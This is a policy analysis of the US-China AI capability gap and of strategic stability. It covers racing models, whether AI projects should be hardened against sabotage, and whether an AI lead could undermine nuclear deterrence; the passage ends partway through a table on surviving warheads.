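The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. From the pattern of successes and failures, it estimates an ability *A* for each model and a difficulty *T* for each task:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(*T* − *A*))

CAISI estimates how far a Chinese model lags by finding when the best American models had the same ability. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by April 2026, was about eight months behind. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a Chinese model released in June with an American one from December 2025.

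Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Two other studies cover only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is about Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

| Comparison | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, overall (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
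| Chinese and American models, overall (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Chinese and American models, overall (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, overall (Epoch AI) | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

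The trend is unclear. UK AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed, but Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models has grown from three months to four. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

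Estimates of the lead depend heavily on the choice of test. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had beaten the top American models at front-end coding. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking, and Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind overall. On benchmarks DeepSeek chose itself, its V4 Pro was only two months behind, rather than eight. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results are probably the better guide.

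Gaps also look smaller as percentages. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model leading by 2.7 percent in March. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scores only about 5 percent higher than GPT-5, although OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

The lags in the table show how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but a follower deciding whether to attack wants to know how long it will take to reach the leader's current level. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on its index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a follower would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

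The gap in computing power is larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15 percent, though the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. Chinese developers also train their models with less. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148 on the index, against 150 for GPT-5, so catching up seems to take much less computing power than leading.

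### Models that nobody has released

CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro compares only released models, and a government would care more about what its rival has in the laboratory. Suppose the leader holds each model back for three months before release, and the follower for one. A six-month gap between released models would then mean an eight-month gap between the projects. If the follower held its models back longer than the leader did, the gap between the projects would be smaller than the gap between released models.

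CAISI's own results suggest how much restricted models can matter. Its July assessment included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on a test of writing software exploits, while GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, scored 41 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent.

A leader that stops selling its best models also prevents rivals from distilling them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, today's short gap is weak evidence that the gap would stay short once an American company reserved its strongest system for internal research. China would then have to rely on theft or its own research.

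### How automated research could stretch a short lead

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Wildeford and Delaney that a country with automated AI research could leap ahead even from a small lead. They quote Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it automates its research and starts working ten times faster. The follower continues at the normal pace and automates its own research six months later. By then, the leader has made another 60 months' worth of progress.

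| | Research at normal speed | Research at ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead in calendar time** | 6 months | 6 months |
| **Progress the follower is missing, at the normal pace** | 6 months | 60 months |
| **The same gap on Epoch AI's index** | 7 points | 70 points |

The original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro of April 2026 are 33 points apart, about half of 70. Nobody knows whether the index would mean much over a 70-point range, but the comparison shows why a lag measured in months can mislead. Even at the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead contains a year of progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3, writing that the gap was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now".

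The size of the gap in this example is the leader's speed multiplied by the follower's delay. If spies could deliver a copy of the automated research system one month after it started, the follower would be 10 months of progress behind instead of 60. Theft can therefore keep the short-lead argument valid, but only if the follower can steal quickly and repeatedly.

Stealing the leader's model may not be enough to keep up. Delaney acknowledges that China could fall behind for lack of computing power even if it had the same models as the United States. Suppose the follower has a fifth as many chips as the leader, whose research runs at ten times the normal pace. If research speed is proportional to computing power, the follower can use the stolen system to work at only twice the normal pace, so it falls another eight months of normal progress behind each month. If speed grows only with the square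 root of computing power, the follower works at about 4.5 times the normal pace and falls five and a half months further behind. Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with ease, which is some evidence that a follower could keep up, but Moonshot was using an approach that others had already found. A leader with automated research would probably publish much less.

The gap might also be temporary. If the speedup lasts only three months before research hits some limit, the follower will fall at most 33 months of progress behind. It then has its own three-month speedup, and nine months after the leader automated its research, the gap is back to six months of progress. The danger to the follower depends on what the leader could do in those nine months. If building new weapons takes years, the leader might gain little from its advantage, but if it can use the system to disable the follower's project, the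 follower may never get its own speedup.

### Why a close rival can encourage a sprint

A short lead gives the leader less time to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*. If it is safe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If it isn't, a disaster leaves everyone with 0, so losing is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

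Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the follower behind by *L*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *L*, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *L*. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The follower gives up if *s* is no greater than *L*/*e*, so this is the highest level of safety the leader can afford:

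Leader's safety level = *L* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

If full safety would slow a team by 12 months, a six-month lead gives *L* = 0.5. The chance of disaster is then:

| Lead | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 1 month | 92% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. In one case, two teams with an enmity of 1 could be anywhere from zero to 12 months apart, and neither knows even its own capability. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. If both teams know how far apart they are, the chance averages 67 percent. A small cut in safety only slightly improves an uninformed team's odds of winning, but it can decide who wins when both teams know the race is close. More competitors also raise the risk. With five uninformed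 teams instead of two, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

This result is a problem for people who want rivals to see each other's progress, but the model leaves out most of their reasons for wanting this. Its teams choose only once and cannot use what they see to enforce an agreement or threaten sabotage.

*Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different conclusion about close races because the states in its model can wait. In each period, a state either deploys the technology or keeps studying it. Further study makes the technology more powerful and safer, and a state that fully masters it can deploy it without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e* and a disaster is worth −1, where *e* is less than 1.

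In their model, the most dangerous rival can be one that is behind but still has a fair chance of winning by cutting corners. In a simplified example, a state expects to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of losing anyway. If winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.5*e* and waiting is worth −*e*, so the state deploys if *e* is above 0.2. A state with the same risk of disaster but only a 2 percent chance of winning would deploy only if *e* was above 0.83. A state that has caught up understands the technology better and can deploy an equally powerful version with less risk, so it has less reason to gamble. The leader may also hurry, to finish before its rival causes a disaster.

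In both models, rivals too far behind to compete add little danger, and more enmity never makes a race safer. The models differ when rivals are evenly matched. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team can only trade safety for speed, so evenly matched teams are the worst case. In the later model, safety improves with time, and two equal states can each hope to win without gambling. The later model seems to describe AI fairly well while a decisive system is still some years away, but the older one is probably the better guide in the last weeks before deployment, when there is little time left to learn.

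Stafford and colleagues note that more openness could turn hopeless competitors into capable ones. Open-weight models could do this for many countries at once. Sharing safety research can also increase the danger. In one of their examples, with *e* at 0.3, neither state deploys the most powerful version it can build when each attempt has more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. If research cuts that chance to just under 17 percent, both states deploy it, and the overall risk of disaster rises. Larger safety improvements make the race safer.

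### More states and groups able to sabotage

The spread of AI also increases the number of governments and private groups that could attack a project. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Wrecking a training run is much harder than breaking into a browser, but an employee's browser is one way into an AI developer's network. If open-weight models stay about six months behind at hacking, anyone will be able to download next summer roughly the hacking ability that only the leading companies have this winter. Defenders can use those six months to find and fix flaws, although the Firefox case shows that publishing a fix can help an attacker.

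Restraint is harder to maintain among many potential attackers. If each has a 95 percent chance of leaving a project alone in a given year, the chance that all of them do is 90 percent with two attackers but only 36 percent with twenty. Having more suspects also makes it harder for the victim to know whom to punish, and it might blame its main rival for somebody else's attack.

Attacks by criminal groups or small states with their own grievances would not make MAIM's threat more effective, because these attackers have no reason to spare safer projects. An AI builder would face much the same danger however carefully it worked, which gives it a reason to finish sooner.

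Diffusion therefore makes a follower less tempted to strike, provided it expects to keep up even after the leader automates its research. It also makes the leader, and any follower close enough to win, more tempted to sprint. Policies that slow diffusion have the opposite effects. If export controls and the crackdown on distillation stretched the American lead from six months to nine, the chance of disaster in the *Racing to the Precipice* example, with an enmity of 1, would fall from 50 to 25 percent. But if research then sped up tenfold, China would be behind by 90 months of progress at the normal pace instead of 60, so it would have more reason to attack before the speedup began.

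## Whether AI projects should stay vulnerable to attack

A follower that wants to stop a leader before the leader's research speeds up needs a target it can damage. The leader could remove that target by hardening its project, which here means protecting it by any method, from tighter network security to spare data centers. Supporters of MAIM and several RAND analysts both draw on the Cold War, but the supporters ask leaders not to harden too far, while the analysts recommend hardening.

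Nuclear theory can support either view because it favors leaving cities vulnerable and protecting weapons, and an AI project resembles a city in some ways and a weapon in others. Schelling thought the balance was most stable when each side could destroy the other's cities but not its missiles. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses partly reflected this idea, and some of its supporters opposed defending cities but were willing to defend missile fields.

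### A city or a weapon

One view is that countries are less likely to attack each other's AI projects when both projects are vulnerable. Suppose two countries have expensive AI projects that their economies rely on, and neither can protect its own. Each leaves the other's alone because it has as much to lose. If one country hardened its project, it could attack without fearing a similar attack in return, and its rival would be as alarmed as if that country had built a missile shield over its capital.

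Wrecking an AI project that is about to prove decisive removes a danger to the attacker, whereas bombing a city doesn't make the attacker safer. In this respect the project is like a bomber parked on an open airfield, whose exposure tempts a rival to attack. On this view, hardening the project should calm both sides.

The bomber comparison is also flawed because a protected AI project may guarantee that its owner wins, and in Tan's model the loser has no credible second strike. A protected bomber force, by contrast, guarantees that its owner can retaliate, which does no harm to a rival that doesn't attack.

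A simple calculation shows when each comparison fits. Let *T* be the loss a state expects if it leaves its rival's project alone, and *e* the chance that an attack would prevent that loss. Let *V* be the value of the state's own project, *R* the chance that the rival's retaliation would destroy it, and *C* everything else the state would lose by attacking.

Attacking is worthwhile when *T* > (*C* + *RV*) / *e*

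If *V* is 50, *C* is 10, and an attack on an exposed project works 80 percent of the time, the threshold for *T* is 62.5. A rival's project that is only a commercial nuisance might have a *T* of 10, so mutual exposure protects both projects, just as it protects cities. If the project comes close to a decisive advantage and *T* rises to 100, the same exposure gives the other side a reason to attack, though the data center may look no different from outside.

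Now suppose that hardening cuts an attack's chance of success to 20 percent.

| Hardened projects | Attack if the expected loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 62.5 |
| Only the target's | 250 |
| Only the attacker's | 25 |
| Both | 100 |

Two hardened projects are safer from attack than two exposed ones, but how much safer depends mostly on *C*. When both projects are equally exposed, the threshold simplifies to *V* + *C*/*e*, because hardening makes each side harder to hurt but also less afraid of a reply. If *C* is only 2, as it might be for deniable sabotage, hardening both projects raises the threshold from 52.5 to 60. Mutual hardening therefore discourages missile strikes much more than it discourages hacking.

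It also leaves both countries freer to sprint, which MAIM is meant to discourage.

### Jervis's four situations

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis provided a way to sort these cases. He was studying the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe, even if none of them wants to attack. He argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions.

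Jervis divided the balance between offense and defense into a question about money and a question about timing. The first is whether a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of defense. If it can, an arms race should die down. The second is whether a state does better by launching an attack or by absorbing one, and a crisis should stay calm if absorbing one is better.

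The other condition is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A state cannot invade with a fort's fixed guns, but it can use tanks either to invade or to stop an invasion. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognize each other and identify an aggressor by what it buys.

| | Jervis's judgment | Nuclear version | AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offense is easier, and preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Vulnerable missiles aimed at each other | Exposed projects that outsiders cannot check |
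| **Defense is easier, and preparations look alike** | A milder dilemma | Well-protected land-based missiles | Hardened projects that outsiders cannot check |
| **Offense is easier, and preparations look different** | Aggression is possible, but with warning | Missile submarines that the other side can hunt down | Exposed projects open to inspection |
| **Defense is easier, and preparations look different** | Doubly stable | Missile submarines that nobody can find | Hardened projects open to inspection |

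Jervis thought most of history belonged in the second row. Europe before 1914 came close to the first because its leaders had the exaggerated faith in attack that Van Evera describes. Jervis wrote that they would have been in the fourth if they had understood the technology of the day.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think attackers do, because the largest data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily, most AI developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The two arguments concern different targets. The attacker probably has the advantage if it only needs to stop one project for a few months, but the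 defender probably does if the attacker has to hold back a whole industry for years.

There is less doubt that defensive and aggressive preparations look alike. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A rival that sees a project being hardened against attack learns little about its owner's plans, because a developer worried about theft would take many of the same steps as a government planning to dominate the world.

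Even a fort can serve offensive aims. Jervis repeats Winston Churchill's account of a 1936 remark by the German foreign minister. The minister expected Central European countries to change their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border, because they would see that France could no longer march into Germany to help them. The forts were no threat in themselves, but they made it safer for Germany to threaten its other neighbors.

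A hardened AI project raises the same worry, so the fourth row is less reassuring for AI than for submarines. If inspectors at a hardened site reported that the leader had begun forbidden research, the follower would know about it but have no easy way to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to stay "visible and vulnerable" to each other, which corresponds to the third row. For now, a follower that believes one project could be decisive has good reason to think it is in the first row.

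### The argument for staying exposed

Hendrycks and Khoja ask states to avoid only the kinds of hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, so MAIM does not require AI developers to stay vulnerable to every attacker.

Delaney gives separate advice to readers who would welcome a MAIM regime and to those who would rather see the United States race. The first group should want data centers in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people, and less than the highest level of network security. The weaker security would let foreign governments see more of what a project was doing and make them less likely to use missiles, because hacking would be enough. The second group should want the opposite, with early hardening and a promise of severe retaliation.

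States have agreed to stay vulnerable to attack before. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. This made Japan safer, because American forces could not easily attack it without fortified bases. It also left the Philippines exposed, but Jervis notes that taking them might have weakened Japan enough to expose it to a counterattack.

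The bargain lasted more than a decade. Japan then withdrew from it and completed its conquest of the Philippines in 1942. Staying exposed had suited the United States only while Japan was content with what it had. An AI leader that agreed to stay exposed would be taking a similar risk, although it could rebuild a data center much more easily than it could retake an occupied country.

For mutual exposure to restrain a state, the state must also know that its own project is exposed. Governments know that missiles can reach their cities, but a government with hidden access to its rival's network may not know that the rival has access to its own. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a confrontation without realizing that hackers had already compromised it, and that both sides could go to war expecting to win. In the calculation above, a state that wrongly thinks a reply would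 succeed only 20 percent of the time will attack when it expects to lose more than 25, just as it would if it had hardened its project.

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat continued hardening and a refusal to talk as proof of hostility, the kind of inference Jervis distrusted. He cites a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical proverb that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Acheson knew the treaty was defensive, so he took any objection to it as a sign of guilt. Similarly, a frightened AI builder may harden its project because rivals keep threatening it. Its refusal to talk is better evidence of hostility than the hardening, but the refusal could also come from fear of revealing weaknesses.

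### AGI Rideout and the argument for resilience

Mazarr thinks MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. In his view, peace lasted because both sides had a second-strike capability, and a regime of constant threats to strike first would give that up. Under the strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would protect its AI industry, keep up with its rivals' progress and preserve many ways to retaliate.

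The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published at RAND in April 2026, is modeled on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. They believe that an all-out race, driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would endanger the United States itself. Their strategy mainly calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries.

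With Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible. Rideout is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists the measures in more detail: hardened, dispersed and duplicate facilities, protection for key staff, an agency to develop countermeasures quickly, and an intelligence center to watch foreign AI. The review doubts that this would be as cheap as the strategy's supporters suggest, since money and engineers would have to come from research. It also argues that Rideout is inconsistent in rejecting the idea that spies could reliably tell when a rival was close to AGI while relying on them to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. The inconsistency seems smaller than the review suggests, because a new weapon usually has to leave the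 laboratory for testing and production, whereas a research breakthrough does not.

A more serious objection in the same review is that AI might improve itself so fast that a country which survived the transition would only postpone its defeat, because resilience to attack wouldn't keep it from falling behind. Mazarr predicts instead that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no country could gain total dominance at a single moment. If he is right, *T* stays low, and there is little reason to attack a project whether or not it has been hardened. Otherwise, hardening could protect a project that ends the balance of power.

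The Cold War also suggests a compromise between Rideout and MAIM. A government could protect its means of retaliation, including its hackers and the finished AI models they use, and leave its largest training projects exposed. This would be like defending missile fields but not cities. An attacker would still expect retaliation, and a country in the lead would still have reason to fear sabotage if it raced ahead. The plan's weakness is that the same AI systems may do both the hacking and the research. If so, rivals would have trouble telling whether a protected system was for retaliation or research.

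### The danger of the transition

Even if two hardened projects would be safer than two exposed ones, the process of hardening them could prompt an attack. While a leader is hardening its project, the follower can see that it will soon lose its last good chance to attack.

The follower in an earlier example saw a 40 percent chance that the leader's project would prove decisive. The follower would lose 100 if that happened, and 30 by attacking. Suppose an attack would work 80 percent of the time, and the follower will eventually learn whether the project is decisive.

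| Follower's choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Attack now | 38 |
| Wait for the evidence, if the project stays exposed | 20 |
| Wait for the evidence, if the leader finishes hardening first | 40 |

The follower should wait if the project will stay exposed. But if hardening will cut an attack's chance of success to 20 percent before the evidence arrives, a later attack would not be worth making, so the follower should attack now, even if the leader only wanted to keep out thieves.

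Whether the evidence arrives before hardening is finished matters more than how fast the leader builds. A site that takes four years to harden gives the follower a deadline, but the follower has no reason to hurry if the evidence is likely to arrive in two. The degree of hardening also matters. If an attack on the hardened site still had a 40 percent chance of success, the follower would lose 36 by waiting, slightly less than by attacking now.

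Hardening is safest when few people expect the project to be decisive. In this example, it provokes an attack only if the follower thinks the project has more than a 37.5 percent chance of being decisive. If attacking costs the follower only 10, that threshold drops to about 14 percent. A government that intends to harden its project should therefore start early. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 suggests the safest years to do so may already be passing.

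Once one side has finished hardening its project, the danger is that it will attack the other. In the earlier table, a state with the only hardened project attacks when it expects to lose more than 25, compared with 62.5 when both projects are exposed. Its rival can foresee this and so has another reason to attack before construction ends.

Taking turns in smaller steps would help. If each side first cuts an attack's chance of success from 80 to 50 percent, and only then to 20 percent, the side one step ahead would have a threshold of about 44 during the first step and 40 during the second, instead of 25. Jervis similarly argued for breaking one large exchange between wary states into many small ones, so that neither gains much by cheating on any of them.

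Two past cases offer some reassurance that states can become less vulnerable without provoking an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union replaced exposed bombers with buried missiles and submarines, and neither attacked the other in the meantime. France did not attack Germany while Germany was building its western forts, although attacking might have been wise. But neither case is very similar to AI. Protected missiles only let their owners retaliate, whereas a protected AI project could let its owner win. Jervis also suspected that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how exposed their forces were. Governments today have the theory those leaders lacked, so a state that is behind in AI is more likely to notice that its chance to attack is disappearing.

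The United States could also adopt Rideout while China judged it by MAIM's standards. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report*, Beijing might see hardening as preparation for a breakout. This is more likely because Rideout would not slow AI down, so Chinese officials would see American projects becoming safer from attack while still advancing at full speed. A pledge of restraint might help, but only if Chinese officials believed it.

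### When one side has less to lose

The calculations so far assume that both sides' projects are equally valuable. When their values differ, mutual vulnerability does more to restrain the country with the more valuable project. If the American project is worth 100 to the United States, the Chinese project is worth 20 to China, and both are vulnerable, the United States should attack only if it expects to lose more than 112.5, while China should attack if it expects to lose more than 32.5.

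MAIM's supporters could accept this, because the leader is the country they most want to restrain. It is a worse result for anyone who hopes that mutual vulnerability will prevent attacks altogether.

Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has little hope of competing in AI. In the extreme case where Russia's own projects are worth nothing to it, the threshold falls to 12.5, and no threat against Russian data centers can raise it. To bring the threshold back to 62.5, the United States would have to threaten Russia with another 40 in losses elsewhere, perhaps to its power grid or armed forces. A dispute over AI could quickly spread to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

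Hardening works better against such a state because it does not depend on what the attacker owns. If the United States hardened its project, Russia's threshold would rise from 12.5 to 50 without any new threat. Although meant for Russia, the protection would also make a Chinese attack harder, and Chinese leaders would have only Washington's word that it was not aimed at them.

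## Whether a rival's approach to decisive advantage could lead to nuclear war

A government that cannot hack a rival's hardened AI project may still have nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that such a government might accept a risk of nuclear war if it thought the rival's AI threatened its survival as an independent state. It would first have to reach four conclusions.

| Conclusion | What the government must believe |
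|---|---|
| Its nuclear deterrent is about to fail | The rival's AI will soon make it possible to destroy its weapons, paralyze its command system or shoot down its missiles |
| The rival would exploit this | The rival would threaten its survival, whatever it promises now |
| Milder measures won't work | Sabotage has failed or is impossible, and there is no time to rebuild the deterrent |
| Nuclear weapons offer something better than submission | A nuclear threat or attack would stop the project, and the likely retaliation is less bad than submission |

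The government could doubt any of these. It might think that the rival is far from a decisive strategic advantage, or that the advantage would be temporary, and either belief would give it a reason to wait. In the earlier model of preventive war, a war that was destructive enough was never worthwhile, so the government would attack only if it also considered submission almost as bad as nuclear war.

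A government whose rival is approaching decisive advantage might make a nuclear threat long before it was willing to attack. Suppose submission would bring a loss of 80 and all-out nuclear war a loss of 100. A nuclear threat has a 60 percent chance of stopping the rival, a 30 percent chance of failing and a 10 percent chance of starting a war. The government should then make the threat if it sees more than an 18 percent chance that it will otherwise have to submit. Now suppose a nuclear strike on the rival's data centers would end the project but have an even chance of starting all-out war, with a loss of 20 if war did not follow. The strike is worthwhile only if the government would otherwise have more than a 75 percent chance of having to submit.

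A nuclear threat works only while a state can still carry it out, so a state that expects to lose its deterrent has to act beforehand. This argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

### Fearon's case for the survival of nuclear deterrence

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a rival's approach to decisive advantage probably couldn't lead to nuclear war. He starts from Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

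Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size and strength mattered most. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by running a greater risk of nuclear war. AI could make a country much richer and better armed without changing this. To change it, AI would have to enable a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defense.

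A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable AI system could reliably estimate the odds of success. Suppose, for example, that a strike has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must work. The strike succeeds 37 percent of the time if each step works 99.9 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the time if each step works 99.99 percent of the time. A planner who had never run the operation would have trouble telling these two cases apart.

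The defender can make the attacker's task harder with decoys and random choices. If a general picked a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI system could predict which one. The crew of a missile launcher could choose hiding places the same way.

Hackers might instead try to disable the networks that carry launch orders. Fearon proposes physically isolating those networks from all others (an air gap) and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the victim recovered.

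Missile defense has to work against hypersonic missiles and orbiting weapons that can change course unpredictably, and against large numbers of decoys. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a state from smuggling small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or sending them into ports on underwater drones. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses. Fearon also passes on a colleague's suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, Russia could keep its missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could keep its own in Lake Superior.

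Fearon's conclusion applies to states that protect their forces well and keep adapting them. He accepts that AI could reduce the retaliation an attacker should expect, and that the arms racing needed to restore deterrence might be dangerous. He has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash a country's leaders, although he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the main worries.

### Submarines, launchers and command networks

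Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined the same question in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and explained their reasoning in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Nuclear submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI seems better suited to finding mobile launchers, because it can search satellite images much faster than human analysts. But a defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster.

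Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command system. An attack on the network might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to find and destroy the remaining weapons. But testing the malware on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and disabling the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's orders to retaliate after Britain's destruction.

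An analyst named Coates reaches a similar conclusion in a manuscript that *Demonstrating Restraint* cites as forthcoming. Coates argues that technical conditions make a country unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if it alone had powerful AI. The country would have to solve several very hard technical problems together to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level.

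Under all these arguments, a threatened state could still go through periods of weakness, because it may adapt more slowly than AI advances. Winter-Levy gives a Cold War example. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, yet neither side attacked. The American advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike, so this is only modest evidence of how a state would behave if it expected to lose its whole deterrent.

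### The case that AI could defeat a deterrent

Nuclear forces take decades to change. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, giving navies technology by 2040 that nobody had expected until the end of the century.

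*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* compares a sudden jump of this kind to an imaginary 1950s in which the United States had long-range missiles while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. Both sides would have been tempted to strike first, the Americans before the Soviets built safer forces and the Soviets before the Americans attacked. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the military advantage from AI "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think only a swift and very substantial lead could undermine nuclear deterrence.

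Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed version of this case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make the equipment affordable by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would look for mobile launchers and the wakes of submarines, laser satellites would search the top 200 meters of the sea, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the missiles that survived the strike. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might cut the death toll of an attack from millions to tens of thousands and weaken leaders' moral objections to launching one.

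The argument depends on cost. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would win. But that would take a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one, which would make the two weapons cost the same.

Even a tenfold cut in the cost of interceptors may be optimistic. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research, engineering and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, a $10 million interceptor would still cost between $3 million and $5 million. Pimpale expects further savings on components and on the paperwork that makes military equipment expensive. Those savings would have to be very large, especially if the other side could add cheap decoys to its missiles.

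### How many warheads would survive

Suppose a state has 300 warheads and its rival tries to destroy them all. The table shows the result with and without a missile shield that stops 90 percent of the surviving warheads, assuming each warhead's survival is independent of the others'.

| | 95% effective strike | 99% effective strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Surviving warheads, on average** | 15 | 3 |
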